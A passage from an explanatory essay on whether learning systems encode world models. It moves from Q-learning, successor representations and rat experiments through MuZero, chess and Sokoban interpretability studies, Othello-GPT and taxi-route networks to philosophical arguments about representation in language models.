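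The follower of Rorty can grant both points. But several ways of dividing an environment into states will usually pass the test. For example, the theorist could treat the two halves of the kitchen as separate states and still have fixed transition probabilities. Whether she uses three states or four then depends on what she wants the robot to do. The proof takes her choice of states as given, so it can't show that the flat itself is divided in either way.

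## Learning what to do versus learning how the world works

A robot that does well at many different goals must encode how its surroundings respond to it, but it could learn to do so without anyone training it to predict. In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, a model-free learner and a model-based one can behave identically for a long time, as the two walkers did. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something and see how each first responds.

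### Two learners in one maze

Suppose a left turn at the entrance of a maze leads through the west corridor to the west room, which holds 10 pellets of food. A right turn leads through the east corridor to the east room, which holds 2.

Q-learning is the best-known model-free method. For each action *a* in each state *s*, the learner stores a number Q(*s*, *a*), its estimate of the total reward that will follow. When it takes the action, receives a reward *r* and reaches a new state *s*′, it corrects that number:

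Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here max Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest estimate for any action in the new state. The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose α is ½, γ is 1 and every estimate starts at 0. On each walk, the learner turns, follows the corridor and eats. On the first walk to the left, only the estimate for eating in the west room changes, from 0 to 5. On the second, the estimate for following the corridor rises to 2.5, and on the third, the estimate for turning left rises to 1.25. After many walks in both directions, the estimates at the entrance approach 10 for left and 2 for right, so the learner turns left.

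A model-based learner stores a table of where each turn leads and a list of how much food each room holds. At the entrance, it looks up both turns, finds 10 pellets to the left and 2 to the right, and also turns left.

The experimenter then swaps the food, carries each learner to the two rooms and lets it eat there. The Q-learner corrects its estimates for eating in those rooms. But the rule changes only the estimate for the action just taken, and the learner has not turned at the entrance or followed a corridor, so its estimates for the two turns are still 10 and 2. It therefore turns left and gets 2 pellets. If it then tried the two sides alternately, both estimates would be 6 after three walks each way, and the estimate for turning right would become higher only on the fourth.

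The model-based learner changes two entries in its list of food. At the entrance, it works out that left now leads to 2 pellets and right to 10, so it turns right on its first try.

A Q-learner could pass this test if it kept a record of its old walks and applied its update rule to them again, because the new estimates for the rooms would then spread back to the entrance. But that record would also contain information about where each move leads.

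### The successor representation

A third kind of learner stores how often it expects to visit each state from its current one, rather than the value of each action or a table of single steps. Peter Dayan proposed this method, called the successor representation, in 1993. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines M(*s*, *s*′) as the expected number of future visits to *s*′ if the learner starts in *s* and follows its current policy, with later visits counting for less. The value of *s* is then the sum of M(*s*, *s*′) × R(*s*′) over all states *s*′, where R(*s*′) is the reward in *s*′.

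*Reward Bases* derives this in two lines. Let the vector **r** list the reward in each state, and let the matrix T contain the transition probabilities under the present policy. The values are the rewards now, plus the discounted rewards one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on:

V = **r** + γT**r** + γ²T²**r** + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)**r** = M**r**

Because the learner stores M and **r** separately, it can change **r** and get the correct new values immediately. In the maze, it expects a left turn to lead to one visit to the west room and none to the east room. After eating in the rooms with the swapped food, it values left at 1 × 2 and right at 1 × 10, so it turns right.

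Suppose the experimenter puts the food back where it was and rebuilds the corridors, so that the west corridor leads to the east room and the east corridor to the west room. She places each learner in each corridor and lets it walk to the end. The model-based learner changes two entries in its table and turns right at the entrance. The learner with the successor representation corrects what it expects from each corridor, but it still expects each turn at the entrance to lead to the same room as before. It turns left and finds 2 pellets.

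| Learner | What it stores | First turn after the food is swapped | First turn after the corridors are rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | How good each action has proved | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | Expected visits to each place, and the food there | Right | Left (wrong) |
| Model-based | What each action leads to, and the food in each place | Right | Right |

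*Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* points out that an agent can learn M by a model-free method, correcting it after each step much as Q-learning corrects its estimates. Yet because M is the inverse of I − γT, the whole matrix is enough to calculate T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ, which gives the probability of each single-step transition under the agent's current policy. The agent never does this calculation, which is why it fails when the corridors change.

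### Latent learning and devaluation

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats explore a maze that contained no food for ten days. On the eleventh day they put food at the end. By the next day these rats were making about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there from the start. Tolman called this latent learning, and later argued that the rats had formed a "cognitive map".

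A simple Q-learner could not show latent learning, because without any reward its estimates would all stay at zero. But a rat would not need a full world model to do so, because ten days of wandering would be enough to learn a successor representation. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning this way.

In an outcome devaluation experiment, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then made the rats dislike the pellets by letting them eat some and injecting them with a drug that made them sick. When the rats returned to the lever, it delivered nothing, so they could not learn from pressing it that it led to food they now disliked. They still pressed it less than rats that had not learned to dislike the pellets. However, Adams found that rats trained for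 much longer kept pressing even when they no longer wanted the pellets. Rats can therefore act on what an action leads to or out of habit, depending on how much practice they have had.

Neither experiment distinguishes a full model from a successor representation. To do that, the experimenter also has to change which states lead to which. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes such an experiment with people. Participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then see both sequences again from the second stimulus onwards, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped. Finally, they choose between the two first stimuli, which they have not seen since the change. Either swap should reverse their preference.

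Ida Momennejad and colleagues found in 2017 that people reversed their preference more reliably when the rewards had changed than when the sequences had. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites this result as evidence that people have the weakness expected of a successor representation. But the participants adjusted somewhat when the sequences changed, which a learner with only a successor representation would not do. The simplest explanation is that people rely partly on stored expectations and partly on working out consequences.

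### Models that only have to get the value right

A model-based learner that tried to predict everything would waste most of its effort on details irrelevant to its task, such as the wallpaper in a corridor it has to navigate. Grimm and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model needs to be accurate only about what affects planning.

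Planning programs repeatedly apply a calculation called a Bellman update. It takes a policy and a function *v* that assigns a value to each state, and replaces each state's value with the expected immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the expected *v* of the next state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of such functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

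For instance, suppose a door leads to a blue room 70% of the time and a green room 30% of the time, and both rooms hold 10 pellets. A model in which the door always leads to the blue room has the wrong transition probability. But with γ at 1, it correctly values the door at 10, since 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10. A learner could use this model as long as the number of pellets in each room stayed the same. If someone emptied the green room, the door's true value would fall to 7, but the model would still value it at 10.

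The definition becomes stricter as the set of functions grows. If a function assigns 1 to the green room and 0 to everywhere else, the correct update for the door is 0.3, but the faulty model gives 0. A model that had to be right for every function would need every transition probability to be correct, much as an agent does if it has to handle enough different goals. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) relaxed the definition by requiring only that the model give the correct long-run value for each policy.

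The best-known program of this kind is MuZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2019. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and set records on Atari video games. AlphaZero searched through future positions using the real rules of each game. MuZero searches with a model that it has learned:

1. One part of the network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
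2. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
3. A third part estimates, from any hidden state, how good the position is and which actions look promising.
4. A search procedure uses all three to try out sequences of actions, concentrating on the promising ones, and mostly picks the action it has tried most often.

According to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), MuZero's training corrects only its predictions of rewards, values and actions. It doesn't require the next hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the next board. In the paper's experiments, also training MuZero to predict what it would observe made the model slightly more accurate, but the program behaved in much the same way.

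He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, examined how accurate MuZero's learned model was. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which it lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards that actually followed.

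Predictions over a few steps were very accurate, but errors grew with the length of the action sequence, even for the agent's own usual behaviour. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the less accurate its model's predictions were for that sequence. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the policies that the same agents followed later. This limits planning, since a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

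To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues removed the learned hints about promising actions and replaced the learned values with random play inside the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It partly worked in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search with a perfect model. When they restored the hints, the agent did better with planning than without it in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

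Besides saving time, the hints seem to keep the search among actions that the agent often takes, where the model is fairly accurate. Similarly, a walker might rely on a street map that was correct only near her usual routes and never find out how bad the rest was. These were three simple tasks, so the results may not carry over to MuZero playing Go. But they show that an agent can succeed using an explicit world model that is wrong about many of the actions the agent could take.

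### Chess without search

Other programs play well with no built-in planner. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, examines huge numbers of future positions before it moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and gave Stockfish a twentieth of a second to evaluate each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, it rated every legal move and chose the highest-rated one.

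The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, while Stockfish, given the same time per move as in the training data, solved 99.8 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the network can't simply have memorised the answers.

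The network's output is effectively a Q-value, an estimate of how good each action is. The network learned its estimates from an engine that used the rules to search, rather than by trial and error as the learner in the maze did. So the engine did the planning in advance.

The network was also poor at finishing games because it treated all nearly certain wins as equally good, so it could switch back and forth between two ways of winning and complete neither. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win, which means even these games involved a little search. The strongest engines still rely on search. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a computer-chess rating list in April 2026 gave Stockfish 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, which combines a neural network with search, 3444.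 That list uses a different scale from Lichess.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network without search might recognise good moves by their general look or work out later moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this using Leela's network, which plays about as well as the one Ruoss and colleagues trained. They switched off its search and selected 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not. Each puzzle had one best line: the player's first move, the opponent's reply, the player's next move (the third in the line) and sometimes more.

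Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. This allowed three tests of whether it encoded the third move before choosing the first:

- **Swapping activations.** Jenner and colleagues copied the activations for one square from a slightly altered position into the original one. When they chose the square where the third move would land, the correct first move became much less likely, falling by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50 to 13 per cent. On average, even the most influential of the 61 squares that played no special part in the puzzle had less than a third of this effect, measured in log odds.
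- **Cutting a connection.** One component often passed information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Cutting this single link, one of about 1.5 million, had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to 18 per cent or more in over a tenth of the puzzles.
- **Probing.** A probe could read where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy. On an untrained copy of the network, the same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent.

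So the network encodes and uses a future move, and it also encodes something about how pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found dozens of components that link squares a knight, bishop or rook's move apart. When they stopped the components for the relevant piece from passing on information about the third move's square, the network's confidence in the correct move fell sharply in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. This is evidence of part of a world model, because these components help determine what a piece would do from a square it has not yet reached. But the network did not have to learn all of this, because its designers had built in, for every square, which other squares some piece could reach in one move.

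Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to need look-ahead and examined only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer and branching lines. Cruz found traces of the seventh move, though the probe identified it with low accuracy. When he disrupted the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to the first move of another, as one would expect if it had considered both. The effects varied widely with the type of position.

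### Solving a problem and playing the wrong move

Even accurate look-ahead does not guarantee a good move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would have played if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

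The look-ahead seemed to be working in these puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. The part of the network that evaluates positions also rated the position after the correct move higher in 97 per cent of cases. Most of the correct lines involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favoured safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

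On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed, but also to fail 129 that it had previously solved. The preference for safety had therefore sometimes helped the network solve puzzles, rather than simply making it disregard the truth.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in a newer Leela network, which they describe in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. They traced part of the checkmate's low probability to features that gave too much weight to defence around one of White's own pawns. In both studies, the network encoded what it needed to win, but other considerations outweighed it.

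### Plans in a model-free agent

Leela's network learned from the results of search, so it might be less surprising that it looks ahead. A stricter test is an agent that learned from rewards alone. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied such an agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The agent trained for 250 million steps. It had no separate predictor of the environment, but its network ran three rounds of computation before each action.

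Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the board alone. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once, and the agent sometimes began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

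To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the agent's activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the start of the long route read as the next step. With edits to the last of the network's three layers, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively.

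When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the routes they could read from its activations also became more accurate. During training, the agent began to solve more levels with this extra time at about the stage when the researchers could first read its plans well with probes. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues that also reports planning in Sokoban.

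These plans meet the usual conditions for representation because they carry information about future moves, guide the agent, and can be wrong, as when a route turns out to be blocked. But they aren't a complete world model because, like a successor representation, they show what will happen if the agent does what it intends, not what would follow from every possible push. The way the agent replaces blocked routes is some evidence that it can also work out a few consequences of actions it doesn't take, though Bush and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. They found similar plans in another type of network and another game, but left open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

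"Model-free" thus describes how the agent was trained, not what it encodes. But if the rules changed so that boxes slid until they hit a wall, a programmer could correct an explicit table of moves in one place, while this agent would probably need more training. Bush and colleagues showed that the agent could change its plan when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, but those changes were visible on the board. Both this agent and Leela's network receive the whole board at every move, so neither has to keep track of the position, unlike a network trained only on lists of moves.

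## What has been found inside models trained only to predict

A network can be trained on lists of moves from a board game to predict the next move, without being shown the board or rewarded for winning. Companies begin training the language models behind chatbots in the same way, on enormous amounts of text. Researchers call the items in these sequences tokens, and a token may be a word, part of a word or a move. A network might predict tokens well because it has learned which ones tend to follow which, or because it encodes the situation that the sequence describes. Researchers use probes, interventions and behavioural tests to distinguish between these explanations.

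### How researchers look for a hidden map

A probe reads a feature, such as the colour of the disc on one square, from a network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Researchers train the probe on inputs whose correct answers they know and test it on others. They often train a second probe on a network with random weights, because if it does just as well, the first probe's accuracy is no evidence of what the trained network learned. They also tend to trust linear probes more, because these only add up weighted activations, while a more complicated probe might compute the feature itself.

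*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network's activations may allow several descriptions of the same situation, and a probe can't show which of them the network relies on. An unsuccessful probe is also inconclusive, because the researcher may have looked for the wrong feature.

An intervention edits a network's activations. It can show that the network uses them, but only for the inputs and edits that researchers have tried. A large edit may also put the network into a state that no real input would produce.

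Behavioural tests need only the network's outputs. A researcher can give a network two routes to the same corner and check whether it allows the same turns after both. Such a test can uncover contradictions that a probe would miss, but it doesn't reveal their cause. A network that fails might have no map, or it might have one that something else overrides, as when Leela's chess network encoded a winning move but played a different move.

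### A board behind a list of moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the last few moves alone don't determine which moves are legal.

Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a network that learned to produce legal Othello moves reliably from lists of moves alone. A probe of the network identified the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a further test as evidence against memorisation. An Othello game can begin in four ways, and when the researchers left one opening out of the training data, the network did equally well in games that began with it.

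Li and colleagues also edited the network's activations to match a different position, and its predicted moves changed accordingly. This worked even for positions that no series of legal moves could produce, so the network can't have been reproducing a game from its training.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the finding with a thought experiment. Someone playing Othello hears a listener call out next moves, nearly all legal, and then finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. The listener must be using the seeds to keep track of the game. The player could confirm this by moving a seed and hearing whether the next call changed, just as researchers intervene on a model by changing its internal state and checking whether its output changes.

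Linear probes did poorly at first, when researchers trained them to classify each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because Othello-GPT, which predicts moves for both sides in turn, encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" did well. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), this works even in a network with a single layer.

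The network encodes the board in terms that suit its own task, which a follower of Rorty might welcome. But anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, and a disc that is wrong in one is also wrong in the other.

In 2024 a group including a researcher writing as jylin04 argued that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics". As Millière and Buckner describe this claim, the network works out the board by combining many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than by following a single consistent procedure. The combination is usually right. One rule might be that if a player has just moved on a certain square and the next two squares hold certain discs, the nearer disc has changed colour. The network would need separate rules for different parts of the board, whereas a programmer would write one procedure that worked from any square in any direction.

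The network still has a state map, because having one depends on what the network encodes, not how it computes it. But rules that each cover only a few cases are more likely to fail in positions unlike those in training, and they are harder to reuse for anything other than finding legal moves.

### Good directions and an impossible street map

A network can produce legal moves without keeping track of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random encodes nothing about the board, but it chooses a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are so rarely full.

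To do better, one has to look further ahead than the next move. By a classic result about formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two different situations will eventually differ in which sequences of moves they allow. Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests:

- **Compression.** If two sequences lead to the same situation, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
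- **Distinction.** If two sequences lead to different situations, the network should allow some continuations after one that it rules out after the other, and they should be the right ones.

They applied these tests to networks that gave directions in Manhattan. Their street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and they took the starting points and destinations from records of real taxi rides. Each training example listed a start, a destination and the compass direction of every move between them. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly varied the street lengths to account for traffic, and a third from random walks.

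For pairs of places that were not in the training data, the networks gave possible routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time. Of the first network's routes, 97 per cent were the shortest available. The table shows the networks' results on the older and new tests.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
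| Shortest with varied street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The compression column shows how often a network treated two ways of reaching the same situation as equivalent. Some continuations separate two situations, and the distinction column shows how many of these the network recovered.

The low distinction scores may be partly unfair to the first two networks. Vafa and colleagues counted a network as allowing a turn only if it gave that turn a probability above 1 per cent. A driver who knew every street but had learned always to take the shortest way would almost never make a legal turn in the wrong direction, so she would score badly too. This doesn't explain the compression scores, because she would still do the same thing at the same corner however she had got there. The network trained on random walks was not trained to avoid indirect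 routes, and it treated the same situation differently half the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by this third network's routes between 6,400 pairs of places. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when it could not fit a route otherwise. The map still contained streets that ran east but were labelled "north-west", and streets that would need flyovers. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not explain the flaws in the network's map.

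The researchers also tested the networks with detours. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice with the legal turn it rated lowest, though they always left some way of reaching the destination. Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 66 per cent with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, and to 6 per cent with a 10 per cent chance. The training routes averaged a little under 40 turns, so about a third of routes would meet a detour at the lower rate. About a third of routes also failed at that rate, as would be expected if a single detour nearly always made a route invalid.

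The network trained on random walks still completed about half its routes when the researchers overrode three-quarters of its turns. It was trained on far more data than the others, 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million for the shortest routes, so the variety of its routes may not be the only reason. But the shortest-route data contains almost no journeys that continue after a wrong turn, so a network trained on it has little chance to learn how to recover from one.

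### Accurate orbits without Newton's forces

While the detours tested whether a network could do a familiar task from an unfamiliar position, a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could use what it had learned for a different task. They compared Johannes Kepler, who predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their paths, with Isaac Newton, whose laws explained the ellipses and applied to much else.

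Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

The researchers then looked at the network's inductive bias, meaning how it tends to choose among answers that fit the evidence equally well. They trained copies of the network a little further on small new tasks where the right answer depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine what happens next in Newton's mechanics. If the network organised its knowledge around those quantities, it should have given similar answers for similar values of them. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different values and different answers for similar ones.

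They also trained it to predict gravitational force, which in Newton's law is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Even after seeing 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. The researchers then gave it force data from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including one in which force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When they trained a learner on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

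That comparison may unfairly favor the second learner. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network that sees only positions has little chance to learn the mass, which Newton's formula requires. But this doesn't obviously explain why three of the five formulas left out distance.

The network encoded enough to predict where planets would go, so the prediction claim is true of it in that narrow sense. But it lacked a compact account of the motion that it could apply to other questions. Astronomers similarly used an Earth-centred model of the sky to predict the positions of stars without learning what held anything in its orbit.

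The result also leaves open the possibility that networks of this type can learn Newton's mechanics. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why forces failed to emerge and argues that a transformer's inductive biases guide which world model it learns. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into it. The network's designers had therefore supplied much of the physics, but not the law of gravitation.

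### Arithmetic by many small rules

A short procedure can solve arithmetic problems with numbers of any length, but in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models don't use one. They also describe a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons make certain kinds of answer more likely. One neuron raised the likelihood of 5, 005 and 05 the most, and the researchers classified it partly as a rule for results between 4 and 6.

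Suppose a model has to add 47 and 36. One rule might favour answers in the eighties because both numbers are mid-sized, and another might favour answers ending in 3 because the numbers end in 7 and 6. Neither rule performs addition, but together they single out 83. A model with enough overlapping rules will get most sums right and will tend to make errors on sums that few rules cover.

Some networks learn a general method. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so that 10 + 5 = 3 on a 12-hour dial. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also got the new ones right. The researchers examined its activations and found that it placed the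 numbers on a circle and added them by rotation. After learning this method, it lost the parts that had stored memorised answers.

Training a network only to predict does not determine what it will contain. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. Accurate predictions also do not show that a network has learned the general method.

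### Which changes expose a missing map

A network without a coherent map can look competent on familiar questions in familiar circumstances, so testing it on more routes, orbits or sums of the usual kind will mostly confirm that it is good at them. Researchers exposed the weaknesses of such networks by making them deviate from their usual path, bringing them to the same situation in a different way, or asking them something new about the situation they were already tracking.

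Training data made a large difference to two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on games from Othello championships and the other on synthetic games. Vafa and colleagues report that the two scored similarly on older tests, but only the synthetic version did well on compression and distinction. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, that version still played almost perfect games, while the championship version failed immediately. Champions avoid most of the positions that the rules allow, so their games contain few examples of which moves are legal in those positions.

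This fits the results on evolution and on agents with many goals, in which varied demands made it harder to succeed without encoding the structure of the environment. The theorem by Richens and colleagues applies only to agents that do well on a wide range of goals, so it doesn't conflict with the taxi study, whose network gets lost after one wrong turn.

But a network that tracks an Othello board for its original task may not use the board when it learns a new task. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples and checked how they labelled other sequences of moves. A transformer already trained on millions of games and one with no previous training on games both gave the same label to two sequences leading to the same board about 70 per cent of the time. The transformer already trained on games was worse at distinguishing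 sequences that led to different boards.

The researchers found that the trained networks tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. When they trained one of these networks to reconstruct the whole board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the legal moves exactly right. They wrote that it had recovered "enough of" the board for the job it was trained to do.

The design of a transformer may help explain this. It can look back at the whole list of moves every time it predicts, so it doesn't have to store anything about the board for later. A recurrent network carries forward only a summary of fixed size, much as Ben had only Ann's note to go on when he did the outdoor jobs. On a simpler task, tracking a position on a line, recurrent networks did better than the transformer on the same kind of test. This is only suggestive, since the networks differed in other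 ways too.

Networks that scored better on these tests were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the Othello board, such as identifying which colour had more discs.

The 2024 study also tested eight language models that were widely used at the time. Each puzzle involved seating three people in three chairs using clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues left only one possible arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its answers about which further clues were possible matched only 21 per cent of the time. The best of the eight models scored 53 per cent. All eight are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model can solve a puzzle without reliably keeping track of what the clues allow.

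### Whether language models represent anything

Othello-GPT is a small network trained on a game with a 64-square board. Goldstein and Levinstein make the broader claim that large language models represent the world outside their text. They take five conditions from philosophers' theories of representation and argue that language models meet each one. The conditions are that a model's internal states carry information, help cause its behaviour, combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection, such as evolution or training.

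Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a linear probe could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, a model trained on text. When plotted, the locations look like a rough map of the world. This is good evidence that the activations carry information about the world and some evidence that they mirror its structure, but the model might not use the information that the probe reads.

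Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick used GPT-3's behaviour to test for internal structure. They gave the model grids of zeros containing a single 1, along with a few examples that described where the 1 was. After examples that used only northerly and easterly directions, the model could also identify positions to the south and west, even when the researchers had rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched their usual directions. It must therefore have encoded how the directions relate to each other, which it could have learned from text, and used the examples to fit those relations to the grid.

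Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences produced by a hidden process, whose state affected each token but never appeared in the sequence. The best possible predictor would track how likely each hidden state was, given the tokens so far. The researchers found these probabilities in the activations, arranged in the geometric pattern that theory predicted. They also found information about tokens beyond the next one, although training directly rewarded only next-token prediction. The probabilities form a state map with degrees of confidence, the sort of estimate that Ann's notes about the chance of rain had to contain.

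For cases like the taxi study and the bags of heuristics, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model may have representations that are extremely complex and depend heavily on context. That may be right about Othello-GPT, where interventions show that the network uses its representation of the board. It is less convincing for the street map, because if a network treats the same corner differently depending on how it got there, it is hard to identify one thing that its states represent about the corner. A probe could still find the current intersection at least nine times in ten, so the network seems to have represented its current location better than the connections between streets.

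Their condition about selection is hard for text models to meet, because training selects internal states for predicting tokens, which might give those states the function of tracking words rather than things. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can be a means of predicting text, as some grasp of physics would help a model predict the text of a physics textbook. Millière and Buckner doubt that prediction alone is enough. They cite an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that the function of tracking the world could come from later training, in which people's ratings favour factually accurate answers. In that case, a camera or a robot body would be neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world.

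Even a model that represents the world may have no beliefs. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have proposed that a belief-like state should track the truth, be logically consistent, be decodable in the same way across subjects, and guide what the model says. They tested probes meant to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of statements they had learned from, probably because they had learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore conclude that language models have robust representations, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

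### Attributing knowledge as a tool

In *Large Language Models*, Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) take a pragmatist approach, drawing on Rorty and Dennett. They start with John Searle's story of a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Critics of language models use the story to argue that these models don't really understand. But if someone who spoke Chinese took the man's place, people outside the room would notice no difference. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that we never observe real understanding in anyone, but attribute it to other people because doing so helps us predict them and get things done.

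Their example is a person running towards a bus stop. Without knowing anything about her brain, we can suppose that she wants to catch the bus and predict that she will wave to the driver. Similarly, a user might say that a chatbot confuses two people with the same name, and rephrase the question. Whether to talk like this depends on how useful it is. Engineers landing a rover on Mars do better with physics. Scientists may also decline to attribute mental states to language models because they want explanations that are simple and fit with the rest of their theories.

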